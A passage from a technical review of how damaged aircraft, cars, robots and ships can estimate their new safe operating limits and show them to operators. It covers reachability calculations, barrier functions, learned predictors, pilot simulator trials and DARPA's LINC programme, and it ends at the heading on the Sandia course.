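The calculation is fast because its two short equations can be solved directly. Norouzi, Kosari and Sabour (2019) used a full model of the small airliner that NASA flew in its AirSTAR programme, and had to search numerically for each steady condition. Each point took an average of 8 seconds, about two million times as long as the direct calculation. They mapped 168 envelopes, covering the healthy aircraft and various jammed or restricted ailerons and rudders at four altitudes. This required more than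 8.8 million points and 19,600 hours of computing.

No crew can wait that long, so Zhang proposes calculating envelopes in advance and storing them in the aircraft. Stored envelopes also help because a damaged aircraft can safely test itself only near its current flight condition, and a model updated there may be wrong at other speeds, including the landing speed. Zhang's system classifies the damage, retrieves the closest stored envelopes and interpolates between them. In simulations of rudder and wing damage, excessive pilot commands led to loss of control when the system had only a fault-tolerant controller, but limiting the commands to the retrieved envelope prevented this.

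The database is useful only if it contains something close to the actual damage. The 168 envelopes of Norouzi and colleagues include no wing damage and no combined failures, so they would offer little guidance to a crew facing damage like that of El Al flight 1862.

### Reaching a state and returning from it

A trim envelope leaves out manoeuvres, during which the speed or climb angle changes. Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues, in *Safe maneuvering envelope estimation based on a physical approach*, include them by calculating two reachable sets. The forward set contains the states the aircraft can reach from steady flight within a fixed time, and the backward set contains the states from which it can return to steady flight. The safe envelope is the overlap of the two sets. The backward set alone is the "survivable" envelope, since a gust can throw the aircraft into a state that the pilot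 could not have flown to but can still recover from.

The program finds the backward set by starting with a function that is positive inside the region of steady flight, zero on its edge, and negative outside. It then works backward in time, finding for each state the command that does most to bring the aircraft into the region. The equations are linear in thrust, so the best thrust is nearly always the maximum or the minimum.

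The program treats uncertainty as an opponent in a game. At each state, the commands steer the aircraft towards steady flight, while the lift and drag coefficients take the worst values within their error bounds. A state belongs to the set only if some choice of commands can still bring the aircraft to steady flight. In the simulated jet, an uncertainty of 10% in every coefficient shrank the envelope, and 20% shrank it further. A pilot who handles a damaged aircraft gently may therefore get tight limits because gentle flying provides poor data for estimating the coefficients.

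Damage can shift an envelope as well as shrink it. When Lombaerts and colleagues reduced an aircraft's lift by 20% and increased its drag by 20%, it could no longer recover from some steep dives within two seconds, because with less lift it took longer to pull up. But it could recover from steeper climbs and slightly higher speeds than before, partly because the extra drag slowed it faster. A warning that gave only the percentage of capability lost would not show which recoveries had become possible and which had become impossible.

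These calculations soon become too large for an onboard computer. With 100 grid values per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and nine need 10¹⁸. Lombaerts and colleagues split the nine-variable aircraft model into fast, medium and slow layers, and calculated only the slow one, which covers speed and flight path. That calculation assumes thrust, bank and angle of attack can change instantly. Since a jet engine may take several seconds to reach full thrust, the resulting two-second envelope can be too large. Random simulations with the full angle equations matched the calculated boundaries, but they used the same simulated aircraft, so they tested the mathematics and not whether the model would fit an aircraft with a torn wing.

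The machine's position may also be uncertain. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) handles this by enlarging each obstacle by a multiple of the typical position error in the direction where that error is largest. If the damaged car's position error is 0.5 metres and the multiple is 2, the obstacle is effectively a metre closer, and the safe speed falls from 12.6 to 12.3 m/s. A half-second delay in the brakes has a larger effect here, and alone would lower the safe speed from 12.6 to 10.8 m/s.

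An operator may care more about completing the task than about speeds and angles. *Collaborative design of fault diagnosis and fault tolerance control* (2025) defines the set of states from which a machine can still complete the rest of its task after a fault. The calculation works backwards in time and leaves out the parts of the task already completed. If the current state is outside the set, the operator has to change the task.

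### When no allowed command is safe

A controller also needs a quick test for each command, and a control barrier function provides one. For a car at distance *s* from an obstacle, with a guaranteed deceleration *a*, a suitable function is

*h* = *s* − *v*²/(2*a*)

This is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, so the car is safe while *h* is zero or more. The barrier condition lets *h* shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

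*h*′ ≥ −*kh*

where *k* is a positive constant. If the car brakes at *b*, then *s*′ = −*v* and *v*′ = −*b*, and the condition becomes

*b* ≥ *a*(1 − *kh*/*v*)

The brakes also limit *b* to at most *a*. When the obstacle is far away, every command satisfies both conditions. At *h* = 0, only full braking does. When *h* is negative, the car would have to brake harder than *a*, so the set of allowed commands is empty. The controller can issue a warning as soon as the set is empty, without identifying the fault.

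The table shows the minimum braking the condition allows for a car still travelling at 15 m/s, with *k* equal to 1 per second. One controller uses the old deceleration of 8 m/s², and the other uses the new lower bound of 4.0 m/s². The real brakes can reach 4.8 m/s².

| Distance to obstacle | Least braking, old figure | Least braking, new lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0 | 0.8 m/s² |
| 30 m | 0 | 3.5 m/s² |
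| 28 m | 0.6 m/s² | no allowed command |
| 20 m | 4.8 m/s² | no allowed command |
| 14 m | no allowed command | no allowed command |

The real brakes need 23.4 metres to stop the car. The controller with the new bound gives its warning at about 28 metres, which leaves more than 4 metres to spare. With the old figure, the warning comes at 14 metres, when a collision is already unavoidable. An empty set is useful as a warning only if the controller has up-to-date limits. A display could also show the required braking, which would reveal trouble before the set becomes empty, since at 30 metres it is already 88% of the guaranteed maximum.

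The same test works for many machines whose equations are linear in the command. The barrier condition and the actuator limits are then linear inequalities, and an optimisation program can search for a command that satisfies them. *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection* by Antonakis and Kraïem summarises a filter of this kind that Autenrieb designed for a simulated missile. The filter changes the controller's command as little as possible while enforcing limits on angle of attack, load and fin movement.

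Fan, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Safety Critical Systems*, combine the test with a learned model and include a learned estimate of that model's uncertainty in the barrier condition. The controller may depart from the planned path to satisfy this condition and the actuator limits. They prove that the machine stays safe with probability 1, assuming that the learned uncertainty covers all the remaining model error and that the controller knows exactly how the actuators affect the machine, which damage often changes.

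An altered machine can sometimes meet each requirement alone but not all of them together. The loaded example drone can hold its height or bank at 50 degrees, but not both. If the controller identifies the conflicting requirements, the operator can decide which one to give up.

An empty set of allowed commands does not prove that an accident is unavoidable. At 25 metres, the controller that uses the lower bound on braking has no allowed command, although the real brakes could still stop the car. Proving that the car can't stop in time requires assuming the strongest braking consistent with the brake tests, 5.6 m/s². At that deceleration, the car could stop within 20 metres from 15.0 m/s. Above that speed, it can't stop within that distance. Below 12.6 m/s it certainly can, and between the two speeds the test results are not precise enough to determine whether it can.

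*Motion Planning and Control with Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics through Predicted Reachability* (2025) uses this approach for robots entering regions where they haven't been tested. The method bounds how much the equations measured in one region could differ in another. A target is reachable if the robot can reach it even under the least favourable equations, unreachable if the robot can't reach it even under the most favourable ones, and otherwise undecided. In *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026), the bounds widen with distance from the test point, so more targets are undecided far from where the robot has been.

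### Limits when the equations are unknown

The NASA and DLR method assumes that damage changes the numbers in its equations but not their form. The method in *Guaranteed Reachability for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Ornik, 2019) calculates what a machine can certainly do when its equations are unknown. It requires only the machine's response in its current state and a limit on how quickly that response can change from one state to another. Suppose a test at 5 m/s shows that the damaged car brakes at 4.8 m/s². If the deceleration can't change by more than 0.1 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, it must be at least 4.0 m/s² at 13 m/s.

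Ornik's method required commands that could push the machine's state in every direction. Shafa and Ornik (2021), in *Reachability of Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, extend it to some machines without such full control. The machine's guaranteed control authority, which is how far its commands can certainly change its acceleration in any direction it can push, is

*r* = *g* − (*L*₁ + *L*₂) × distance from the current state

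Here *g* is the authority in the weakest of these directions at the current state. *L*₁ bounds how quickly the machine's uncommanded motion changes with the state, and *L*₂ bounds how quickly the effect of the commands changes with it. When *r* reaches zero, the formula can't guarantee any further control.

In their example, a collision has left a drone rolling at 15 rad/s and pitching at 10 rad/s. They set *g* to 111 rad/s² and both *L*₁ and *L*₂ to 1. By the time both rotations stop, *r* has fallen to about 75 rad/s². They conclude that some command can stop the rotation within 0.25 seconds, whatever the drone's exact equations.

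The conclusion depends on the input figures. Shafa and Ornik use a moment of inertia (resistance to rotation) of 0.009 kg m², but the dimensions and masses they list give 0.054, six times as much. With that value, *g* would be only 18.5 rad/s², and *r* would reach zero before the rotation stopped. The listed propeller mass of 100 g may be a misprint, since 10 g would give 0.009. The example covers only rates of rotation. Including the drone's angles and position would violate the theorem's assumptions, so the result does not show that the drone can land.

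Another approach starts from the healthy machine's reachable set, which engineers can calculate before the machine enters service. El-Kebir, Pirosmanishvili and Ornik (2022), in *Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation for Systems with Changed Dynamics*, bound how far the damaged machine can stray from the path of the healthy one. They then remove a margin of that width from the edge of the healthy set, and everything left is still reachable. In a simple linear case, where the gap between the paths grows at a rate of at most *c* × gap + *δ*, the margin after *t* seconds is

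(*δ*/*c*)(exp(*ct*) − 1)

where *δ* allows for lost control and changed dynamics. If *c* is 1 per second and *δ* is 0.1, the margin is 0.17 after one second and 1.9 after three. The method avoids a new reachability calculation, but unless the bounds are tight, its limits soon become too cautious to use.

El-Kebir and colleagues applied the method to a simulated 45-metre ship whose rudder could turn only 20 degrees either way instead of 25. The calculated set of reachable states remained fairly accurate for three seconds. When the ship also slowed by 5%, the true set both shrank and shifted. The calculation cuts the same margin from every side, so it left out many states that the ship could still reach.

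Both methods require someone to set the bounds before the full extent of the damage is known. Bounds that are too wide produce no useful limits, and bounds that are too narrow make the guarantee false. Choosing them is hardest for abrupt effects. A wing near its stall angle can lose much of its lift after a small change in attitude, and a test a few degrees away would not reveal this.

### Learned predictors of failure

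A system can also learn to predict failures from many simulated examples. In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how far a research car would stray from its planned path after an actuator fault. The car can drive, brake and steer each wheel separately. They chose this approach because computing exact reachability is too slow for their ten-variable model of the car.

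The data came from 33,300 simulated runs, one for each combination of 222 stretches of road in the German city of Braunschweig, 15 manoeuvres and 10 actuator conditions. The network's inputs describe the road, the manoeuvre, and the steering angle, steering speed and torque still available at each wheel. Reuter and colleagues cut runs off at a deviation of 0.675 metres, the clearance on each side of the car in an average lane. The car can compare manoeuvres before choosing one and reject any whose predicted deviation is too large.

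The network predicts a range for each deviation, and conformal calibration adjusts the width of that range. For 90% coverage, an engineer might set aside 99 runs that the network did not train on and measure how far each true deviation fell outside its predicted range, counting the distance as negative if it fell inside. The engineer sorts these 99 numbers from smallest to largest and widens every future range by the 90th. A new deviation then has at least a 90% chance of falling within its range, even if the network predicts poorly, because larger errors widen the ranges more.

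An average of 90% can hide much worse performance on rare faults. If the steering is healthy in 90% of drives and the ranges are right in 95% of those, the overall average is 90% even when the ranges are right in only 45% of the drives with damaged steering. Reuter and colleagues therefore calibrate separately for different groups of cases. Each group needs enough runs of its own, which makes it hard to cover unusual combinations of faults.

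The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. The simulated car drove at 30 to 50 km/h on roads from one city, and the faults were random reductions in actuator performance. The network has no input for the car's mass, so it would predict the same deviation for an empty car and a heavily loaded one. It also depends on a separate system to identify the faulty actuator correctly. Calibration can correct for different loads or misidentified faults only if the calibration runs include them.

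Antonakis and Kraïem use a learned model's own uncertainty to detect unfamiliar conditions. The model's estimated uncertainty rises sharply outside the range of its training data. Their controller steers a simulated aircraft away from states where the uncertainty exceeds ten times its level on the training data, which removes the need to specify the limits by hand. They write that the lack of theoretical safety guarantees currently blocks industrial use of reinforcement learning for envelope protection.

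This safeguard can also fail after a hardware change. If a wing loses lift at a speed and attitude that are common in the training data, the model's uncertainty stays low even though its predictions are wrong. The residual would still show the error, because it measures the difference between the predictions and the aircraft's motion. A persistent residual is a reason to withdraw a displayed limit until the system has a new model.

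## Simulator experiments: telling pilots the new limits

A calculated limit helps only if the pilot or the automation acts on it. American Eagle flight 4184 crashed in icing conditions near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994. Ackerman, Seefeldt and colleagues write in *Flight Envelope Information-Augmented Display for Enhanced Pilot Situation Awareness* that the automation had handed control back to the pilots without indicating which commands were still safe. Several research groups have since shown calculated limits to pilots in simulators and measured whether the pilots flew differently.

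### Icing and the standard display

An airliner's primary flight display shows airspeed on a vertical scale, with red bands at speeds that are too low or too high. On a conventional display, stored tables set the positions of these bands from the flap setting alone, so the low-speed band does not move when ice on the wings raises the stall speed.

In *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness*, Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues replaced the stored limits with limits calculated in flight by the NASA and DLR method. An amber band above the lower red one covered the speeds at which a 35-degree bank would stall the aircraft. The display also marked the steepest safe bank and the climb and descent rates the aircraft could hold steadily. Twenty airline pilots, averaging 14,700 flight hours, flew approaches in crews of two in a full-motion simulator.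 Each crew used both the new and the conventional displays, and half the crews used the new one first.

In the icing scenario, the crew saw a message about wing ice at the start, and the route then required them to slow to 210 knots in a turn and later to 170 knots. With the conventional display, six of the ten crews exceeded the calculated limits without knowing it, though in a sample this small the true proportion could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The limits were set 2 degrees below the stall angle, so exceeding them did not necessarily mean a stall. With the new displays, crews extended the flaps at higher speeds and kept significantly larger margins in both speed and angle of attack.

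The calculated limits may not account for all of the improvement. In the same runs, crews also had a prediction of their flight path for the next five minutes and alerts that warned them up to 45 seconds before a conflict with the limits.

*Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm* (Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of a more forceful system at Delft. Seven airline pilots flew a simulated aircraft similar to an Airbus A320 with both fixed and adaptive limits, some starting with the fixed limits and others with the adaptive ones. The adaptive system showed the limits on the display, stiffened the control stick near them and blocked commands that would exceed them. Air traffic control asked the pilots to fly as slowly as possible, and ice then built up gradually in gusty wind before a turn.

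With the adaptive system, the pilots again kept significantly larger margins in angle of attack, speed and bank. The block, which stops the aircraft at the edge of the envelope, could explain the larger minimum margins. The larger average margins are harder to explain that way and suggest that the pilots changed how they flew. With the fixed limits, one experienced pilot briefly exceeded the true stall angle and lost more than 10 degrees of available bank without any indication of it. With the adaptive system, the same pilot flew faster and banked more steeply in the turn, but stayed at least as far from the bank limit.

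Pilots who fly a scenario twice may do better the second time because they have practised. NASA's ICEPro study, *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection System*, avoided this problem by dividing 29 pilots into two groups, only one of which had icing cues and alerts on its displays. Both groups flew the same approaches, and the group with the cues had fewer potentially hazardous upsets.

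### Emergencies with a trained procedure

Telling pilots the new limits made less difference when they had a procedure to follow. Another NASA scenario used the misaligned stabiliser from the previous section. The elevators were already close to their limit holding the nose down when air traffic control ordered the crew to abandon the landing and climb. High thrust and a steep climb push the nose up further, so the crew had to limit both speed and climb rate to keep some elevator movement in reserve.

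Six crews kept a larger minimum elevator margin with the new displays, three kept a smaller one, and one showed almost no change. If the displays had no effect, at least six of the nine crews whose margins changed would improve by chance about one time in four. Crews climbed less steeply on average with the new displays, but their choice between the autopilot, automatic thrust and fully manual control also affected the result. Their speed and climb margins also improved on the second run, whichever display they used first.

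Only a few participants understood why the maximum speed had fallen. Others were puzzled, and one crew thought the new limits came from a software error. The researchers had left the specific failures out of the briefing to see whether the display was intuitive. Pilots learn early that ice raises the stall speed, but they are probably much less familiar with how a misaligned stabiliser affects maximum speed. Crews may therefore need an explanation before they trust an accurate limit.

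At Delft, the pilots also flew into a microburst, a strong downdraught that spreads out near the ground. The standard recovery is to apply full thrust, raise the nose to 20 degrees, and lower it if the stall warning sounds. The adaptive system continuously recalculated the steepest climb the aircraft could sustain, but the pilots used the standard recovery, as they had been trained to do. None of the objective measures differed significantly between the two systems.

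The pilots nevertheless rated their workload lower with the adaptive system, and the difference was clearer in the microburst than in icing. A lower workload is useful in itself, but here it did not come with measurably safer flying. The pilots could see which system they were using, which may have influenced their ratings.

### Showing where the aircraft can go

The pilot of a damaged aircraft has to reach a runway as well as keep the aircraft under control. In *Aviate, Navigate*, a Delft master's thesis inspired by El Al flight 1862, Rijndorp (2016) studied an aircraft that rolls much more slowly in one direction than the other. Its maximum roll rate in the slower direction was 1.41 degrees per second with a moderate failure and 0.70 with a severe one.

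At a roll rate of 0.70 degrees per second, levelling out from a 25-degree bank takes about 36 seconds. At the simulated speed of 170 knots, the aircraft turns roughly another 50 degrees in that time. A pilot who starts to level out at the usual point will fly well past the intended heading, even though the aircraft is under control.

Nine pilots flew both failures with three displays. The standard version showed only the bank limits. The second added the available and current roll rates to the primary flight display, along with the bank angles the aircraft could reach within ten seconds and the angle at which it would stop rolling under full opposite control. The third kept these additions and shaded the area on the navigation map that the aircraft could reach in the next 60 seconds. Curves inside this area showed the aircraft's path at different bank angles, so the pilot could see which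 turn would meet the line to the runway.

The pilots had to join the radio beam leading to the runway as quickly and accurately as they could. Rijndorp told them that the damage might get worse, so they should take a longer route only if they thought a direct approach would fail. In the moderate failure, two pilots took a longer route with the standard display, two with the altered primary display, and none with the map. In the severe failure, many took a longer route when they had no map, but only one flew away from the runway first when the map was available.

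The pilots' choice of route differed statistically significantly across the three displays (p = 0.015), but no pair of displays showed a significant difference. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect. The table gives the p-values for the other flight measures.

| Measure | Moderate failure | Severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the task | 0.26 | 0.016 |
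| Largest bank angle | 0.24 | 0.032 |
| Highest roll rate | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Distance from the beam at the end | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Heading error at the end | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Rate of turn at the end | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Two of the twelve p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the tests were independent and the displays had no effect, at least two would fall below it about 12% of the time. For completion time, the only significant pairwise difference Rijndorp reports is between the standard display and the altered primary display, so the map's own benefit remains unproven. Accuracy at the end was generally best with the standard display, probably because pilots who took a longer route had more time to correct their errors.

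The pilots' opinions favoured the map more clearly. They found it the most useful addition and often said they barely looked at the primary display when the map was visible. Of the additions to the primary display, they valued only the bar showing available roll rates. Median workload was lowest with the map, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.075). With the severe failure, workload appeared to rise when pilots had only the additions to the primary display.

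A separate planning task showed why roll rates alone may not be enough. When choosing a runway, most pilots preferred to make the first turn in the weak direction, to get the difficult part over with. They almost never considered that levelling out of the second turn would require rolling in the weak direction again. The display gave them the correct roll rates, but they still had to work out the consequences several steps ahead.

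The experiment was much simpler than a real emergency. Speed and height were fixed, there was no wind, and the simulator did not move. The display also used the exact equations of the simulated aircraft, so the reachable area it showed was always correct. In a damaged aircraft, the display would have to estimate that area, including the effects of wind and changes in height.

### When the automation overrides the pilot

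Automatic protection can create a new problem if the pilot does not know it is active. In an earlier simulation described by Ackerman and colleagues, a protection system lowered the aircraft's nose in severe windshear to prevent a stall. The pilot, who had only conventional instruments, felt that he had "lost control", although the system may have prevented a real loss of control.

In response, engineers at the University of Illinois and NASA designed a display of the pilot's commands. A square represents every possible combination of pitch and roll command. A lighter rectangle inside it marks the safe combinations and changes size with the flight conditions. A blue dot shows the pilot's current command, and a green dot shows the protection system's estimate of the best safe command. The dots coincide during normal flight and separate when the pilot's command is unsafe.

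This display shows what a speed or bank scale cannot. If the pilot pulls hard while turning, the system may reduce the command before the aircraft reaches any limit. All the flight instruments then show safe values, and only the gap between the dots shows why the aircraft is not responding as expected.

The system can either send the green command to the aircraft or send the pilot's command unchanged and show the green dot as advice. Ackerman and colleagues argue that the pilot should have final authority, because engineers cannot anticipate every failure. The advisory version leaves that authority with the pilot, but it does not protect a pilot who is too busy to look at the display.

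*Inverting the Human/Automation Equation to Support Situation Awareness* (Kirlik, Ackerman and colleagues, 2015) proposed an experiment comparing the two versions with a conventional display. Ackerman and colleagues planned to have 18 participants fly through the same ten wind disturbances under all three conditions. The measures included the number and duration of envelope violations, and an eye tracker would record where the pilots looked. Both papers predicted that automatic protection with the display would work best, but they were written before there were results to test this. *Designing and evaluating an automation display* (Seefeldt, 2015) and *Automation Situation Awareness Display for a Flight Envelope Protection System* (Trujillo, Kirlik and colleagues, 2017) developed the work further.

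Some systems take over only at the last moment. The one in *Piloted Simulation Evaluation of a Model-Predictive Automatic Recovery System* continuously estimates how much height the aircraft would lose if it abandoned the landing, and starts the climb itself if that loss would take the aircraft below a minimum height. It protected the aircraft effectively in simulator tests with pilots. Such a system leaves the pilot in charge for longer than a permanent block on commands does, but it intervenes more abruptly and relies on an accurate estimate of the height loss.

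### A number, a boundary, a force or a block

The simplest signal is a number, such as a new minimum speed of 230 knots. A crew can write it down or receive it by radio, but they have to remember it and keep comparing it with the current speed. It also goes out of date when the aircraft burns fuel, extends its flaps or banks. The NASA and Delft systems avoided this problem by drawing limits that moved along familiar scales. Pilots in both experiments ranked the airspeed limit as the most useful indication and the vertical-speed limit as the least useful.

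A mark on a scale also doesn't show how a limit depends on other flight conditions. With the misaligned stabiliser, the maximum speed changed when the pilot climbed more steeply, so the mark was correct only for the current climb rate. Rijndorp's map shows such combined effects better, at least for turns at constant speed and height.

A pilot can feel a force on the stick while looking elsewhere. One Delft pilot said the force removed the need to scan the display continuously. The pilots ranked the force marking the airspeed limit second among the new indications and the force marking the load-factor limit third. Load factor is the aircraft's lift divided by its weight, and it determines how sharply the aircraft can pull up or turn.

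However, pilots cannot tell from a stiff stick alone which limit they have reached or why it has changed. In *Supplementing Haptic Feedback in Flight Envelope Protection Through Visual Display Indications*, de Rooij, Van Baelen and colleagues added symbols that explained the forces to Airbus pilots. The pilots understood the forces better and spent slightly less time outside the envelope, but their objective performance did not clearly improve overall.

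Blocking a pilot from exceeding a limit works even if the pilot notices nothing. Airbus uses hard limits that a pilot normally cannot exceed, while Boeing prefers soft limits that a pilot can exceed by pushing or pulling harder on the controls. Both kinds are normally fixed, so a hard limit designed for an ice-free wing may still allow an iced wing to stall.

The pilots in the Delft experiment received the signals together, so the experiment cannot show which one worked best. An earlier paper with the same title (Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues, 2016) lists how the system signalled each limit.

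| Limit | Blocked by the controller | Shown on the display | Felt on the stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank angle | yes | yes | no |
| Angle of attack | yes | no | yes |
| Minimum speed | through angle of attack | yes | through angle of attack |
| Load factor | yes | no | yes |
| Climb and descent angle | no | yes | no |

To separate the effects, pilots would have to fly the same failure with the display alone, the force alone and the block alone. The pilots' ratings are a weak substitute for that test. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their confidence that they knew the aircraft's true limits at 7.8 with the stick forces and 7.1 with the automatic protections, but there were only seven pilots and their ratings varied by about one point.

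### Wrong or overcautious limits

A designer can protect against errors in a limit by moving it inwards, but this reduces the aircraft's usable performance. The Delft team calculated this loss for their simulated aircraft at 83 m/s and a height of 4,000 metres.

| Allowance for error in maximum lift | Minimum speed | Steepest bank | Load factor available for a pull-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.9 m/s | 53° | 0.68 g |
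| 5% | 65.6 m/s | 51° | 0.59 g |
| 10% | 67.4 m/s | 49° | 0.51 g |
| 15% | 69.3 m/s | 46° | 0.43 g |

When the limit is only displayed, a 15% allowance makes the pilot fly about 5 m/s faster than necessary, which is usually harmless but lengthens the landing. Under a hard block, the same allowance also weakens an emergency pull-up. Even if the aircraft responded instantly, stopping a 10 m/s descent would take 12 metres of height instead of 7.5. With a soft limit, a pilot about to hit the ground could still stop in the shorter distance.

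A limit that is too generous is more dangerous, particularly because pilots use the freedom it seems to allow. The Delft pilot banked more steeply once the display showed the available bank. Rijndorp's pilots flew more aggressive approaches with the map when the failure was moderate. Rijndorp argues that flying close to a known limit may be safer than flying at an unknown distance from it, but this depends on the limit being right. If the estimator missed a 15% loss of lift, the display would put the minimum speed 5.4 m/s too low, and a pilot who trusted it could stall. Rijndorp suggests tightening the displayed limits or adding softer ones, and cites earlier work in which operators respected deliberate limits once a display showed them.

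In the NASA stabiliser scenario, the elevators sometimes reached the safety limit while speed and climb rate were still inside their displayed limits, and crews sometimes exceeded the displayed limits without using up the elevator margin. The calculation assumed steady flight, but the crews were climbing rapidly. Lombaerts and colleagues also suspected errors in the estimated aerodynamics. A pilot who repeatedly saw such mismatches would have good reason to stop relying on the displayed limits.

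False alarms can undermine trust in a detector even when it is accurate by ordinary standards. The drone's payload test in the previous section gives a false alarm every 58 hours at its highest threshold. If an unexpected change in mass occurs once every 1,000 hours, the operator will receive about 17 false alarms for each real one and would sensibly check before reacting. If the detector waited another tenth of a second before each alarm, roughly nine alarms in ten would be real.

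Warning pilots earlier makes this trade-off harder. *Piloted simulator evaluations of an adaptive loss-of-control avoidance prediction architecture* (Rafi, Schmitz and colleagues, 2021) tested a system that predicts when the aircraft will leave its safe envelope and alerts the pilot beforehand. Predicting further ahead gives the pilot more time to respond, but it also produces more alerts about problems the pilot was already about to correct. These alerts seem false to the pilot, even though the aircraft would leave the envelope if it stayed on its current path.

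The NASA, Delft and Rijndorp experiments did not deliberately vary how often the limits were wrong, so they cannot show how many false alarms pilots would tolerate or how long trust would take to recover after one. The Delft pilots reported little confusion about the automation, averaging 8.1 on a scale where 10 meant never confused, but they had flown only a few short scenarios with it. An experiment on trust would need many uneventful flights, some false warnings and an occasional real failure.

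### Drivers, drone operators and sailors

Airline pilots are unusually well placed to use these displays. They train regularly for emergencies, already watch an airspeed scale with red bands, and often have a second pilot to share the work. The NASA crews also had an hour of briefing and an hour for two practice flights, and they knew that difficult approaches were coming. Even so, one of the ten crews mistook a real limit for a software error. That result is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45% among similar crews, and it provides no estimate for people without their training.

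A driver whose brakes have weakened may have only a second or two to react and has probably never practised with a display of stopping distance. An automatic speed limit might work better than a map of the car's limits, but a driver who doesn't understand it could mistake it for an engine fault. Drone operators can't feel the aircraft move, and a delayed radio link can make a displayed boundary out of date. Sailors usually have more time, so a map of where a damaged ship can still turn might suit them well, although currents would move the boundary. These differences are reasons to test each group separately, since the studies of pilots measured none of them.

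The simulators also lacked much of the pressure of a real emergency. Rijndorp notes that people under severe time pressure may stop making decisions rationally, so they might use the same display less effectively. The Delft icing runs ended soon after the final turn, and Rijndorp's ended before the descent to the runway. Better margins during the approach should make a safe landing more likely, but neither experiment measured whether the pilots could land.

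## Field trials: DARPA's ground robots and boats

Most of the tests so far covered one part of the problem, such as a controller, a method for calculating limits or a display. In 2021 DARPA announced Learning Introspective Control (LINC), a research programme to combine these parts on real vehicles. A LINC system is meant to notice that the machine has changed, restore control, calculate the new safe operating envelope and tell the operator what the machine can now do.

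### DARPA's diagnosis

DARPA's example is the Humvee, a military truck designed to last 15 years. The US military is modernising these trucks to extend the fleet's average age to more than 37 years, and their users will need modifications that the original engineers could not have anticipated. A skilled technician can fit a custom remedy, but it may take months or years to obtain. According to *LINC*, DARPA's web page for the programme, the operator currently bears the burden of controlling a damaged or modified vehicle.

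In its announcement, DARPA blamed the weakness of existing machine learning largely on the bounds on a system's operation and the assumptions in its model, both of which engineers set at design time. Earlier experiments illustrate both problems. The algorithm of Zhou and colleagues could not register disturbances beyond its preset bounds, and Eschmann and colleagues left out of training a delay that probably made some of their drones oscillate.

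Removing the bounds would not solve the problem, because an adaptive controller can become unstable without them, as in the Rohrs counterexample. LINC can therefore widen the range of changes a machine can handle, but some changes will always fall outside that range.

DARPA divided the work into three research areas. The first is sensing a change, restoring control and calculating new operating limits, using only the machine's own sensors and actuators. The second is communication with the operator, who should receive status updates, cues for safe actions, a choice of options and an explanation of what the system is doing. DARPA argued that existing diagnostic displays are not always intuitive, and that interpreting them adds to the operator's workload and can lead to wrong actions. The third is testing, starting with a realistic physical model and ending with a military-relevant system.

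### A controller that adapts four numbers

*MAGIC-VFM* (Lupu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes MAGIC, a controller that a team at Caltech developed for a small tracked robot. Such a robot steers by running its two tracks at different speeds. MAGIC sends two commands, a forward speed and a turn rate. Its model contains a two-by-two matrix whose four numbers give the effect of each command on forward speed and on turning. On a healthy robot, the forward command affects only the forward speed and the turn command affects only the turning.

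Damage changes these numbers. Suppose the tracks are 0.4 metres apart and the right one runs at 30% of its commanded speed. If the controller commands 1 m/s straight ahead and nothing slips, the robot moves forward at 0.65 m/s and turns right at about 100 degrees per second. The forward command now causes turning, so one of the zeros in the matrix has become a large number.

The full version of MAGIC corrects the matrix in four steps:

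1. A camera photographs the ground, and a pretrained vision network converts the image into numbers that describe the terrain.
2. A smaller network combines these numbers with the robot's velocity and produces four basic corrections to the matrix.
3. The controller multiplies each correction by an adjustable weight and adds the results to the healthy robot's matrix.
4. It uses the corrected matrix to work out which commands will produce the desired motion.

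The controller repeats this cycle 20 times a second and updates the four weights each time. One part of the update reduces the residual, another reduces the tracking error, as in the adaptive laws described earlier, and a third gradually pulls the weights back towards zero. The weights act as the last layer of the network, and the other layers stay fixed while the robot drives.

A simpler version, which Lupu and colleagues call the constant-basis version, uses no camera or network. Each of its basic corrections changes one entry in the matrix, so the four weights are the errors in the four entries.

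The tracking and weight errors provably shrink exponentially to within a fixed distance of zero, provided the true weights change slowly. That condition does not hold at the instant a track fails. The guarantee therefore applies once the damage has settled, but offers little assurance in the first moments, when a robot in a narrow passage is most likely to hit something. The model also multiplies every correction by the command, so it predicts zero disturbance when the robot slides down a slope with its tracks stopped, and ordinary feedback has to correct the slide.

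### The indoor test

Lupu and colleagues tested the controllers on an indoor figure-eight course. To simulate a fault, their software cut the right track's speed by 70%, switching the cut on and off in a three-second cycle. The controllers received no signal indicating the fault. The typical position error was 0.102 metres with fixed feedback, 0.079 with the constant basis and 0.070 with the neural network.

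Most of the improvement thus came from adapting four numbers. The network had learned from 20 minutes of driving on outdoor slopes, and a photograph of the floor contains no information about a slow track. The network helped much more when the ground changed. On a straight path across flagstones and then loose gravel, the average error over five runs was 0.130 metres with the constant basis and 0.061 metres with the network. The two versions performed about equally on the flagstones but differed on the gravel, where the robot slipped more. The difference may also be partly due to their starting weights, which came from training in the network version and were zero in the constant-basis version.

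The indoor test is good evidence about control because all three controllers had to follow the same path with the same fault, but it does not show how much capability the robot had lost. If the speed a controller can command from each track is capped, a 70% loss on one side cuts the robot's top straight-line speed to 30% of normal. No controller can restore the lost speed, so a driver who needs it has to know it is gone.

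### The Sandia course

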